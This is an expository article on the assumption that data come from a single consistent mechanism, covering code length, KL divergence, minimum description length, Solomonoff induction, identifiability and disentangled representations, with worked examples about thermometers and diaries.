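# The assumption that data come from a single consistent mechanism, and what it means for representation learning

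## What does it mean to say that data come from one mechanism?

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models encode their inputs. Before a neural network labels a photograph or continues a sentence, it turns the input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the *representation* of the input. Much of the field's theory assumes that a single, unchanging and self-consistent process produced all the data. A more ambitious claim also depends on this assumption, that by learning to compress its data, a model gets closer to the truth about whatever produced them.

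Statisticians call whatever produced a set of data its *data-generating process*. For old weather records, this includes the weather, the instruments and people that recorded it, and whoever decided which records to keep. Researchers seldom know the whole process behind their data, so they make assumptions about it. The phrase "a single data-generating process" can refer to several quite different assumptions, and distinguishing them requires a few basic concepts.

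### Distributions, codes and hidden variables

A *probability distribution* gives every possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose a thermometer with only three marks reads cold on half of all mornings, mild on a quarter and hot on a quarter. Those three fractions are the distribution of its readings.

The distribution also determines how briefly the readings can be written down. If a model gives an outcome probability *p*, encoding that outcome takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is called its *code length*. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) uses this relation throughout to connect learning to compression. For the thermometer, cold can have the code 0, mild 10 and hot 11, so a morning's reading needs 1.5 bits on average. An observer who mistakenly thought hot was the most common reading would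 give hot the one-bit code and use 1.75 bits on average.

Language models fit the same scheme. A *token* is a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, such as a fragment of a word, and a model trained on *next-token prediction* assigns a probability to every token that might follow the text so far. If the three tokens of a short phrase get probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the phrase has probability 1/64 and a code length of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, uses these probabilities to encode text as a string of bits. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each token, keeps a slice of the current interval whose width is proportional to the token's probability. After the last token, it outputs a binary number that identifies the remaining slice. More probable text leaves a wider slice, which takes fewer digits to identify.

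Language models are usually trained to minimise the sum of these logarithms over the training text, called the log loss. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) therefore described current training as a "maximum-compression objective" in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. This sum leaves out the bits needed to describe the model because, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, the sender and receiver must both have the model already.

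A *hidden variable* is a quantity that influences the data without appearing in them. For thermometer readings, the air temperature is a hidden variable. A model with a hidden variable *h* has two parts, a distribution *p(h)* over the possible values of *h* and a rule *p(x | h)* that gives the probability of each observation *x* given *h*. Multiplying the two and summing over all values of *h* gives the distribution of the data. The *observation function* is the rule that maps an event in the world to a recorded datum.

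### The data, their source and their subject

A claim about the distribution of the data may not hold for the mechanism that produces it, and a claim about the mechanism may not hold for the world the data are about, though the three are easy to confuse.

Suppose a thermometer's readings follow a bell curve with an average of 15 degrees and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5. The air temperature might vary with a standard deviation of 4 while the instrument adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 3, because the squares of independent deviations add and 16 + 9 = 25. Or the air might vary by 3 and the instrument err by 4. If both quantities follow bell curves, the readings have exactly the same distribution in either case, so no number of isolated readings can distinguish a changeable climate with a good thermometer from a steadier climate with a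 bad one. A second thermometer of the same kind on the same post would make it possible to tell, because both instruments would measure the same air temperature but have unrelated errors. A mechanism is *identifiable* when no other mechanism, up to harmless relabelling, could have produced the same distribution. In this example, the mechanism is identifiable only with the second thermometer.

The mechanism that produces data also differs from the world the data describe. A collection of ghost stories has a data-generating process, and a scholar could work out in detail how tellers borrow, embroider and pass stories on, but this wouldn't show that ghosts exist. For text in general, the mechanism consists largely of people writing, and the things they write about affect the text only through them. Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that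 "models compress text, not reality".

### Three forms of the assumption

In its weak form, the assumption is only that all the data come from one unchanging probability distribution, called a *fixed distribution*. Work on compression often starts with this assumption. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), for example, posits an underlying distribution that generates text sequences, but notes that it is often unknown in practice. Whether text has a true distribution at all is also disputed. The weak form doesn't specify why the data have the distribution they have. Readings from an outdoor thermometer satisfy it as long as the climate and the instrument don't change. If the scale slips in the sixth year and later readings run two degrees high, the early and late readings no longer share a distribution.

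The middle form, the *single mechanism*, adds that this distribution comes from one process with hidden variables and, more importantly, that the process works the same way for every observation. The thermometer meets this condition because the same temperature brings the column to the same height every time, within a small error.

Data can have a fixed distribution without coming from a single mechanism. Suppose a shepherd and a postmistress in the same village each write a daily line about the weather on an unsigned slip, and all the slips go into one box, half of them from each writer. The shepherd writes "cold" only when the temperature is below 5 degrees, which happens on 20 percent of days. The postmistress writes it when the temperature is below 12 degrees, which happens on 50 percent of days. If slips are drawn at random and put back, the probability of drawing "cold" is 0.5 × 0.2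 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 on every draw, so the distribution is fixed. But no single rule determines the word from the temperature, because at 8 degrees the postmistress writes "cold" and the shepherd does not.

A theorist can fix this by adding a hidden variable for the writer. The box then holds a *mixture of sources*, and one larger process covers it by picking a writer, picking a day and applying that writer's habits. The fix is legitimate but suspiciously easy, because any fixed distribution comes from some mechanism. In the trivial case, the hidden variable is the observation itself and the mechanism copies it out. Without limits on the hidden variables and on the rule, the middle form therefore excludes nothing that the weak form allows.

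Theorems about hidden variables therefore limit what the mechanism can be. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the same generator *g* produces every observation *x* from a hidden vector *z*, so that *x = g(z)*. It also requires *g* to be injective, which means that two different hidden states never produce the same observation. The slips in the box violate this requirement in many cases. For example, a slip marked "cold" could come from the shepherd at 3 degrees or the postmistress at 8.

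The strong form, *consistent reports*, is that all observations describe the same world and do not contradict one another. Two thermometers on one post can differ by a tenth of a degree and still satisfy this, because their margins of error overlap. But if for 3 May the shepherd wrote "rain all day" and the postmistress wrote "dry", both slips cannot be true, and adding the writer as a hidden variable does not remove the contradiction. A single mechanism can also produce contradictions, as when a forgetful diarist writes up each day twice, both times from memory and by the same unreliable habit. Text on the scale used for language models is full of contradictions, and Krestnikov starts from the observation that the same question gets contradictory answers in different documents.

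Consistency does not by itself imply a single mechanism. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer follow different rules, but their readings of the air temperature are fully consistent. The strong form is called "strong" because the argument from compression to truth requires it in addition to the other two forms.

### How representation learning came to state the assumption

In this field, the assumption took shape as a hypothesis about what good representations do. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012; journal version 2013), a review, observed that the success of learning algorithms depends largely on how their inputs are encoded. It hypothesized that this is because some encodings entangle and hide the "explanatory factors" behind the data more than others. In the review's example, light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces combine to produce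 an image, and a shadow can create the appearance of an edge where no object ends. A good representation would separate these factors, which are mixed together in the pixels.

In probabilistic terms, Bengio and colleagues treated a representation as the result of inferring the hidden factors *h* from the observation *x*, which is written *p(h | x)*. This inference is hard because independent causes become dependent once their common effect is observed. Their example is a burglar alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. The two events are independent, but once the alarm has rung, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

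They presented the hidden factors as an assumption rather than a discovery. The factors appear in a list of general-purpose priors, which are assumptions built into a learner before it sees any data, alongside smoothness and sparsity. Under this prior, different underlying factors generate the distribution of the data, and what a learner finds out about one factor mostly still applies when the others change. They left open how to recover the factors, asking whether maximising likelihood under a good model, which is equivalent to minimising code length, would be enough to separate them or whether the learner needs further priors.

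Later papers stated the hypothesis as a formal model, in some cases for language. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) and *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) both assume that hidden, discrete concepts generate text. In the latter, these concepts include tense, plurality, sentiment and topic, and an unknown process turns them into words. Both papers derive a close link between the representations of a next-token predictor and the probabilities of those concepts given the preceding text. Because the derivations assume that concepts generate the text, they are not evidence that real text is generated this way.

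A recent statement extends the idea to all kinds of data at once. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, set down what they call the Platonic Generative Process. There is one hidden space *X*, a set of points with *K* numerical coordinates each. Every domain *i*, such as photographs or sentences, has a generator *gᵢ* that turns a hidden point into an observation. A trained model then encodes the observation by a function *φᵢ*, and the hypothesis is that some further map *ψᵢ* completes the way back:

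*ψᵢ(φᵢ(gᵢ(x))) = x* for every hidden point *x*.

Photographing a scene, encoding the photograph, and applying the correction recovers the original scene exactly. (The same authors also use "strong" and "weak" to distinguish agreement item by item from agreement between whole distributions.) They say most recent methods for aligning models or extracting concepts from them implicitly assume a process of this sort.

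Taken literally, the assumption is very demanding. If every generator is reversible, a photograph and a caption of the same scene must each determine the scene completely, but the caption "a dog on a beach" does not specify the dog's colour. The earlier solution for the diaries has the same problem. If the writer of a slip were part of the shared hidden space, a photograph of the sky that evening would have to show whether the shepherd or the postmistress wrote the slip.

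*Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) gives a looser and more believable version, in which each kind of data depends on both shared and private hidden factors. Dhimoila and colleagues tested their method on artificial data of this kind, with two views that shared 8 factors and had 24 private factors each. When training included a penalty for failing to translate matched pairs from one view to the other, the method recovered nearly all the shared and private factors. So it doesn't need the full hypothesis, at least on data built to have a clean division between shared and private factors.

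### The argument from short codes to facts

These pieces are enough to state the argument that leads from compression to truth:

1. A shorter code means a better match to the distribution of the data.
2. A matched distribution reveals the mechanism that produced it.
3. The mechanism reveals facts about the world.

Moving from codes to distributions requires only the weak form of the assumption. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) states the usual result that the expected code length shrinks as the model's distribution approaches that of the data, and is shortest when the two match. The observer who took hot for the common reading can save a quarter of a bit a morning by correcting the mistake, but no more. The result no longer applies once the scale slips, because the best code for the first five years is not the best for the sixth.

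Inferring the mechanism from the distribution requires both the middle form of the assumption and identifiability. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a trained classifier can recover the hidden vectors up to a linear transformation when those vectors cluster around a fixed direction for each class and pass through an injective generator. Outside such conditions, a model that matches the distribution perfectly may still not determine the mechanism. For example, the figure of 0.35 for "cold" fits two diarists, the shepherd and the postmistress, and a single diarist whose threshold lies between theirs equally well.

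The strong form of the assumption would be enough for the last step, from mechanism to world. If all reports describe one world and none is false, anyone who can decode the reports can learn the facts. Whether a weaker form is enough depends on how the reports go wrong. Suppose 21 villagers keep diaries, and each is right about rain on 70 percent of days, with independent errors. Their diaries contradict each other almost daily, but the majority is right on about 97 percent of days. Now suppose all 21 copy the forecast from one almanac, which is also right on 70 percent of days. The contradictions disappear and the diaries compress far better, but the majority is right on only 70 percent of days.

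## Why would shorter descriptions lead toward the true mechanism?

The argument from codes to facts begins with an identity about code length. Let *p* be the true distribution of the data and *q* the distribution that a model uses in its place. The outcome *x* costs log₂(1/*q(x)*) bits and occurs with probability *p(x)*, so the model needs on average

*L(q)* = Σ *p(x)* log₂(1/*q(x)*)

bits per outcome, where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Williams (2023), in *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, multiplies and divides by *p(x)* inside the logarithm, which splits the average into two parts:

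*L(q)* = Σ *p(x)* log₂(1/*p(x)*) + Σ *p(x)* log₂(*p(x)*/*q(x)*).

The first sum is the *entropy* of *p*, written *H(p)*. It depends only on the data, so no choice of model can reduce it. The second is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) from *p* to *q*, the expected extra code length from using *q* instead of *p*. The natural logarithm of a positive number *t* is at most *t* − 1, with equality only at *t* = 1. Setting *t* = *q(x)*/*p(x)* and averaging over *p* shows that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*. The expected code is therefore shortest when *q* = *p*.

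Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8. Its entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits, which is the minimum average number of bits needed to describe each toss. A model that treats the coin as fair needs 1 bit per toss, 0.278 bits above the minimum. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 needs 0.786 bits on average, which is better but still 0.064 bits above the minimum.

A code length of 0.786 bits per toss doesn't show how good a model is when the coin's entropy is unknown. The model could be a slightly wrong model of the 0.8 coin or a perfect model of a coin that lands heads about 76.5 percent of the time. Comparing two models on the same data doesn't require knowing the entropy, because it cancels and the difference in code length equals the difference in KL divergence.

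The KL divergence also weights each error by how often the outcome occurs. If a model halves the probability of a kind of sentence that makes up one in a million, the error adds less than a millionth of a bit per sentence to the average code length. A model can therefore have a nearly optimal code and still be badly wrong about rare outcomes. But if the model assigns zero probability to an outcome that can occur, the KL divergence is infinite, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, even when the two distributions otherwise agree closely.

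This derivation relies on the weak form of the assumption in its first line, where it uses *p(x)*, because the average makes sense only if one distribution governs all the outcomes.

### Paying for the model

A learner has only a sample from *p*, not *p* itself. If *q* can be any distribution, the shortest code for the sample comes from the *q* that gives this exact sample probability 1. That code is zero bits long, but it is useless for the next observation.

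The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle closes this loophole by charging for the model as well. In its simplest version, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls crude MDL, the learner picks the hypothesis *H* that minimises

*L(H)* + *L(D | H)*,

the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data *D* with its help. This is a *two-part code*. For a hypothesis that gives probabilities, the second part is the familiar log₂(1/*P(D | H)*).

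As data accumulate, they outweigh the learner's preference for simple hypotheses. Suppose the learner needs no bits to call the coin fair and 7 bits to name another probability of heads. After 20 tosses with 16 heads, switching to 0.8 shortens the description of the tosses by 20 × 0.278 = 5.6 bits. This is less than the 7 bits needed to name 0.8, so the learner stays with the fair coin. After 1,000 tosses with 800 heads, switching saves 278 bits on the tosses, so the learner switches.

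An experiment that Grünwald reports shows why fit alone is a poor guide to the mechanism. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt compared two laws from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities such as light intensity relate to sensations such as brightness. Stevens' law is *y* = *ax*ᵇ and Fechner's is *y* = *a* ln(*x* + *b*), each with two adjustable parameters and some random noise. They generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67 percent of them. Although both laws have two parameters, Stevens' law can fit more patterns, including patterns in the noise. Later versions of MDL, which Grünwald calls refined, directly penalize a model for this flexibility, and so favour Fechner's law when both fit equally well.

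Charging for the model raises the problem of what to charge. A hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another, so a careless choice of code makes the result arbitrary. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, showed how much a good code can achieve. They defined a quantity called the index of resolvability, and Barron and Cover's *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* (1991) gives the formula as

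*Rₙ(p)* = min over *q* of [ *L(q)*/*n* + *D(p‖q)* ],

where *L(q)* is the number of bits needed to describe the candidate *q*, *n* is the number of observations and *D(p‖q)* is the KL divergence. They proved that this index bounds the rate at which the two-part learner converges to the true distribution.

If *p* itself is on the list of candidates, choosing *q* = *p* makes the divergence zero, so the index is at most *L(p)*/*n*. For a distribution that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is 0.1 bits per observation after 10,000 observations and 0.001 after a million. If *p* is not on the list but the list holds ever better approximations, the minimum falls at first on a rough candidate with a short description, and later on more accurate candidates with longer descriptions. The learner converges nearly as fast as one with prior knowledge. Zhang (2006) later derived a more general inequality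 that improves some of the classical results in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*.

Results of this kind establish *consistency*, which means that if the data come from a distribution the method can approximate arbitrarily well, then with enough data the method will very probably find a good approximation to it. In *D(p‖q)*, *p* is the true distribution that the proof assumes, and the index goes to zero only if the candidates come arbitrarily close to it. If every candidate differs from *p* by at least some fixed amount, the index levels off above zero however much data arrive. Grünwald treats consistency as a sanity check on MDL rather than its purpose, because the principle's main originator, Jorma Rissanen, refused to assume a true distribution.

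Even when the true hypothesis is among the candidates, the shortest description can come from a false one. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider a fair coin that lands tails *n* times in a row. Describing these data takes *n* bits under the fair-coin hypothesis and almost none under "always tails", so MDL selects "always tails". Such runs are rare, and the guarantee applies to typical data. But a true hypothesis can also produce unusually clean data, for instance when measurements follow a complicated law without error. Vitányi and Li say, admittedly "with some amount of overstatement", that MDL then treats the data as noisy observations of a simpler law and returns the simple false hypothesis instead of the complex true one.

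### Every program at once

Barron and Cover's learner needs a list of candidates. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff in effect proposed putting every computable distribution on such a list.

The proposal depends on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string and then halts. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because even the shortest program would have to contain the record. By the *invariance theorem*, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same string in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. For short strings, though, this constant can be large relative to the complexity itself. A worse problem is that no program can find the shortest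 program for every string, so Kolmogorov complexity is *uncomputable*. The complexity of a distribution μ, written *K(μ)*, is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities to any precision requested.

Solomonoff induction doesn't look for the shortest program. It gives every program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length and lets all of them vote. In the notation of Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, the probability of a string *x* is

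*M(x)* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*program*)),

where ℓ is length in bits and the sum covers all programs whose output begins with *x*. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then *M(x1)*/*M(x)*. If only two programs fitted the data so far, one of 10 bits that continues with 1 and one of 12 bits that continues with 0, their weights would stand in the ratio 4 to 1, and the prediction would be 80 percent for 1.

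How good are these predictions? Suppose a computable distribution μ generates a sequence of bits. At each step, take the difference between the probability that *M* gives to the next bit being 0 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square the difference. Solomonoff's theorem, as Vitányi and Li state it, is that the expected sum of these squares over the entire infinite sequence is at most

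*K(μ)* ln 2 / 2.

For a mechanism that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 347, so the average squared error over a million predictions is at most 0.00035. The expected number of predictions in which the probability is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000, however long the sequence runs.

The proof is short, and Goldberg and colleagues give a version of it. Since μ is computable, some program of length *K(μ)* describes it, and that program is among the programs that *M* combines. So *M* gives every string at least 2^(−*K(μ)*) times the probability that μ gives it. Taking logarithms shows that a code based on *M* is never more than *K(μ)* bits longer than a code based on μ, for strings of any length. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the expected excess is a sum of KL divergences, one for each prediction. Their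 infinite sum is therefore at most *K(μ)* bits. By Pinsker's inequality, when an outcome has two possibilities, the KL divergence in bits is at least 2/ln 2 times the squared difference between the two probabilities. Dividing *K(μ)* by 2/ln 2 gives the bound.

The argument relies on the assumption of a single computable source in its first step, where the program for μ is one of the programs that contribute to *M*. Without that program there is no lower bound on *M*, and the later steps need that bound. Vitányi and Li say that finding a universally valid predictor is impossible in general, so they restrict the task to computable μ.

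Because the distribution μ covers whole sequences, the restriction still allows conditions to change along the way if a program can compute how they change. A thermometer whose scale shifts on some day in its first ten years satisfies the assumption. Specifying the day takes about 12 bits, which raises the bound by about 4, and specifying the size of the shift takes a few bits more. The box of slips from the shepherd and the postmistress also satisfies it, because one program can contain both writers' habits and a rule for choosing between them. The theorem still holds when there are many sources, but the mechanism takes longer to describe. A million writers whose habits took 1,000 bits each to describe would add a billion bits to *K(μ)* and about 347 million to the bound. Over 10 trillion bits of text, that comes to an average squared error of at most 0.000035.

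So Solomonoff's theorem requires neither the middle form of the assumption nor the strong one, but it guarantees only good predictions of the data. If 21 villagers copy their diaries from an almanac, a Solomonoff predictor learns to forecast the diaries, including the entries for the 30 percent of days when the almanac is wrong.

The predictor also doesn't have to settle on a mechanism. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, where the evidence so far makes 1/3 twice as likely. The best hypothesis is 1/3, but the best prediction for the next toss is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which matches neither hypothesis. They also show that for typical sequences the shortest program has enough weight in the average to be used for prediction on its own. However, if two programs assign the same probabilities to everything, their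 relative weights never change, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

The predictor does learn how much of the data can be predicted. In another of their examples, the digits of π alternate with random digits. The predictor's probabilities converge to 1/10 for each possible random digit and to 1 for each correct digit of π.

### When the truth is out of reach

Practical learners choose from a much smaller set of distributions than all the computable ones, and the true distribution is usually not in it. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. The code-length identity still applies, and since the entropy is fixed, the model with the shortest expected code is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. A learner can therefore at best find the closest distribution in its set.

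The closest distribution a learner can represent may still be far from the true one. One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001, which a one-line program can print. A learner that can only represent independent tosses of a biased coin correctly discovers that a quarter of the bits are 1s. This shortens the description from 10,000 bits to about 8,113, but the learner can't shorten it further. It has compressed the data and found a true regularity without learning anything about the loop that produced them.

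In other cases misspecification does little harm. Grünwald also considers data that follow the exponential function, plus noise, for inputs between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals the exponential function, but an MDL learner that fits polynomials chooses higher degrees as the data grow, and its curve gets arbitrarily close to the true one on that interval. The fit is not guaranteed to hold outside the interval, where any polynomial eventually diverges from the exponential.

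Even the nearest distribution may be the wrong target if the learner has a purpose other than compression. Suppose one weather forecaster gives a probability of 99.9 percent to its pick each day, rain or dry, and is right on 90 percent of days. Another gives 80 percent and is right on 80 percent of days. Coding the weather takes 0.998 bits a day with the first forecaster's probabilities and 0.722 with the second's. A learner that minimizes code length would choose the second forecaster, which is wrong twice as often. A third forecaster that made the same picks as the first but gave them 90 percent would be just as accurate as the first and need only 0.469 bits a day, but it isn't among the learner's options.

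Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, showed that MDL can fail more seriously when the true distribution lies outside the model. In the classification problems they constructed, where the task is to assign each input to a category, MDL keeps choosing an overly complex hypothesis that predicts worse than another available one, no matter how much data it receives. Ordinarily one expects overfitting to disappear with more data. Bayesian learning, which weights hypotheses by prior probability and fit, can fail in the same way.

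It is unclear how often this happens outside constructed examples. Grünwald cites several researchers who saw MDL perform badly in practice when no candidate was close to the truth. Viswanathan and colleagues dispute one of those cases and argue that the problem disappears under a more reasonable coding scheme. Some modified versions of MDL avoid the failure, but Grünwald notes that they no longer have a natural interpretation in terms of code length. If so, they lose the link between compression and learning that the argument relies on. Grünwald finds it "a bit ironic" that MDL works most reliably when the true distribution is among the candidates, since Rissanen designed it not to depend on there being one.

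### Language models as compressors

All this applies to language models because their training loss is a code length. Goldberg and colleagues recount that in 1996 Schmidhuber and Heil trained a small neural network to estimate the probability of the next character and used its output to compress text. Delétang and colleagues used large language models to compress images and audio as well as text. They also used compressors such as gzip to generate data, giving a possible continuation a higher probability if it took fewer extra bits to encode.

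By the code-length identity, a language model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. Lower expected loss on fresh text from the same source therefore means a smaller divergence. Nobody can tell from the loss how much divergence remains, because the entropy of text is unknown.

The loss does not include the length of the model's own description, which is considerable for a large network. A billion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 2 gigabytes, so a two-part code that included them would be far longer than the text of any modest corpus. *Prequential coding* avoids this by having the sender and the receiver train the same network in step. The sender encodes the first passage with the untrained network, both sides train on it, and the sender encodes the next passage with the improved network, repeating this until the text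 ends. The sender transmits the training program and the encoded text, but never the weights. The length of the encoded text is the sum of the losses on each passage before the network trained on it, so memorising a passage afterwards does not shorten the code unless the passage comes up again. A network that learns quickly gets a short code even if it is enormous. Calling a large network a simple explanation of its data makes most sense when description length is measured this way.

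Wan and Mei go further and compare training with Solomonoff induction. They point out that although Solomonoff's distribution is uncomputable, computable functions can approximate it increasingly well. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite side. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the information in a message by its probability under some source, whereas Kolmogorov measured it by the length of the shortest program that produces that particular message, without reference to a source.

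### How far the comparison with Solomonoff holds

A neural network and Solomonoff's predictor both assign probabilities to the next symbol given everything before it, and both are scored in bits. For either one, a regularity is worth learning exactly when it shortens the code. If the network's probabilities were never lower than Solomonoff's by more than a fixed factor, the proof of his bound would also apply to the network, with the logarithm of that factor added to *K(μ)*.

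But there is no reason to think that a network meets this condition, and it doesn't help much that Solomonoff's distribution can be approximated. A computer can approach *M(x)* from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but there is no general way to compute how far it still has to go, since that would make *M* computable. An approximation of this kind can still be arbitrarily far off after any feasible amount of computation.

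An ordinary compressor can be optimal for a huge class of statistical sources and still miss a simple mechanism. The Lempel-Ziv algorithms compress data by replacing repeated phrases with references. For every source whose statistics stay stable over time and show up in a single long sample, their code length per symbol converges to the best possible. Yet Goldberg and colleagues mention a sequence that LZ78, one of these algorithms, doesn't compress in the long run. The sequence consists of the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, written one after another, and a very short program can print it.

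A large neural network is much more flexible than LZ78, but cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that any efficient method can close the gap completely. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs, and most modern cryptography requires such functions to exist. Goldberg and colleagues explain that if an efficient version of Solomonoff's method worked for all sources with fast programs, one-way functions would not exist.

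A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short secret key into a long stream of bits that look random to any efficient test. Suppose the program and its key take 1,000 bits together. Solomonoff's predictor would have a total squared error of at most 347 on the stream. Guessing 50 percent for a bit that is already determined adds 0.25 to the error, so the predictor can make the equivalent of fewer than 1,400 pure guesses before it must get nearly everything right. If the generator is secure, an efficient learner does hardly better than a coin toss on every bit, however much of the stream it has seen. The mechanism is short, fast, unchanging and perfectly consistent, but efficient learning by compression doesn't find it. The search takes too much computation, and neither more data nor a stronger assumption about their source would remove that obstacle.

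This limit applies to networks trained by *gradient descent*, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in many small steps that each reduce the loss a little. Gradient descent also follows only one path through the possible settings of one network, whereas Solomonoff's method keeps every program that still fits the data. It may stop at a setting that is not the best the network could represent. The network does a limited amount of computation for each token and can take in only a limited stretch of preceding text, so it cannot represent many computable distributions. The results about misspecification are therefore a closer guide to trained networks than Solomonoff's bound. Trained networks may still favour simple functions in some sense, but that is not the same as giving every program a weight of 2^(−length), which the proof uses.

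Language models may still be good at learning the distribution of text, since people presumably don't write like pseudorandom generators, and restricted kinds of sources may be easy to learn. Goldberg and colleagues describe a result by Hirahara and Nanashima that requires no assumption about cryptography. For a given source, an efficient predictor that is accurate to within a fixed tolerance on most symbols exists exactly when the source has a certain kind of short description, in which each block is described in terms of those before it and can be decoded in a reasonable time. Whether human writing meets this condition is an empirical question. Even if it does, the result guarantees only that a good predictor exists, and Goldberg and colleagues state that the theory doesn't yet provide guarantees for any actual large language model.

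## Does matching the data's distribution reveal the mechanism?

Suppose a learner's model matches the data's distribution exactly. No other model then has a shorter expected code, so it can't learn anything more by trying to compress the data further. Whether the learner has found the mechanism depends on how many mechanisms produce that distribution.

A class of mechanisms is identifiable if no two mechanisms in it produce the same distribution, apart from harmless relabelling. Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) explain in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* that if the data come from an identifiable class, exactly one mechanism in the class has the shortest expected code. Otherwise, several can tie for the shortest, and code length can't be used to choose between them.

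The ambiguity considered harmless varies by theorem. Some theorems guarantee recovery of the hidden variables except for their order and units. Others guarantee it only up to a linear transformation, so each recovered coordinate may be a weighted sum of all the true ones.

### Rotating the hidden variables

Suppose a program draws rectangles. It picks a width *z₁* and a height *z₂* independently, both measured from their averages in standard deviations, and both follow the standard bell curve, or *Gaussian distribution*. A second program instead picks a size *s* and a tallness *t*, again as independent standard Gaussians, and works out the width and height from

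*s* = (*z₁* + *z₂*)/√2 and *t* = (*z₂* − *z₁*)/√2.

These formulas rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The probability density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. So the two programs draw the same rectangles with the same probabilities, and even a billion drawings would not reveal which program made them. But the programs use different basic quantities. Increasing the width by one unit in the first program changes both variables of the second by about 0.7. Rotating by any other angle would also leave the distribution unchanged, so infinitely many programs fit the data equally well.

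For other distributions, a rotation can be detectable. If width and height are spread evenly over a square, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square onto its corner. Size and tallness are then not independent, because the largest rectangles must have a tallness of zero. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to recover independent hidden signals from mixtures of them. It works when each observation is a weighted sum of the signals and the signals are not Gaussian.

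This no longer helps if the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen with showing in 1999 that the hidden sources are then generally impossible to identify. The evenly spread square shows why. We can replace each coordinate with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the result clockwise by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71), then (0.76, 0.24). Applied to every point, this gives two new variables that are also independent and evenly spread over the square, although each depends on both of the old ones.

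Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that, for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many reversible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one true factor changes only one of its coordinates. If a method finds a disentangled representation for one set of factors, the same representation is entangled for the scrambled set, and the data are equally compatible with both sets of factors. Bengio and colleagues had asked whether maximising likelihood would be enough to separate the explanatory factors, and this result shows that in general it isn't.

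The theorem is about arbitrary data, so real images could still have structure that makes the true factors easier to find. To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, such as an object's position and scale. They compared six methods, all based on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which has one network that encodes an input as a distribution over hidden variables and another that reconstructs the input from them. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the method and the strength of its penalty term together explained 59 percent. The rest was due to the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a training run's random choices.

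They also looked for a way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. They tried the training objective of a VAE, which gives an upper bound on code length. Like the other scores they tried, it correlated somewhat with disentanglement but showed no clear pattern. Copying the best settings from a data set with known factors didn't help much either. When both the data set and the measure of disentanglement were chosen at random, the copied settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9 percent of trials.

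These results come from particular methods applied to fairly simple images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats that a model may naturally settle on the true factors when the data have suitable structure. Even then, the distribution alone does not reveal the factors, because finding them depends on how well the model's inductive biases fit the data.

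### Machines that emit the same sequence

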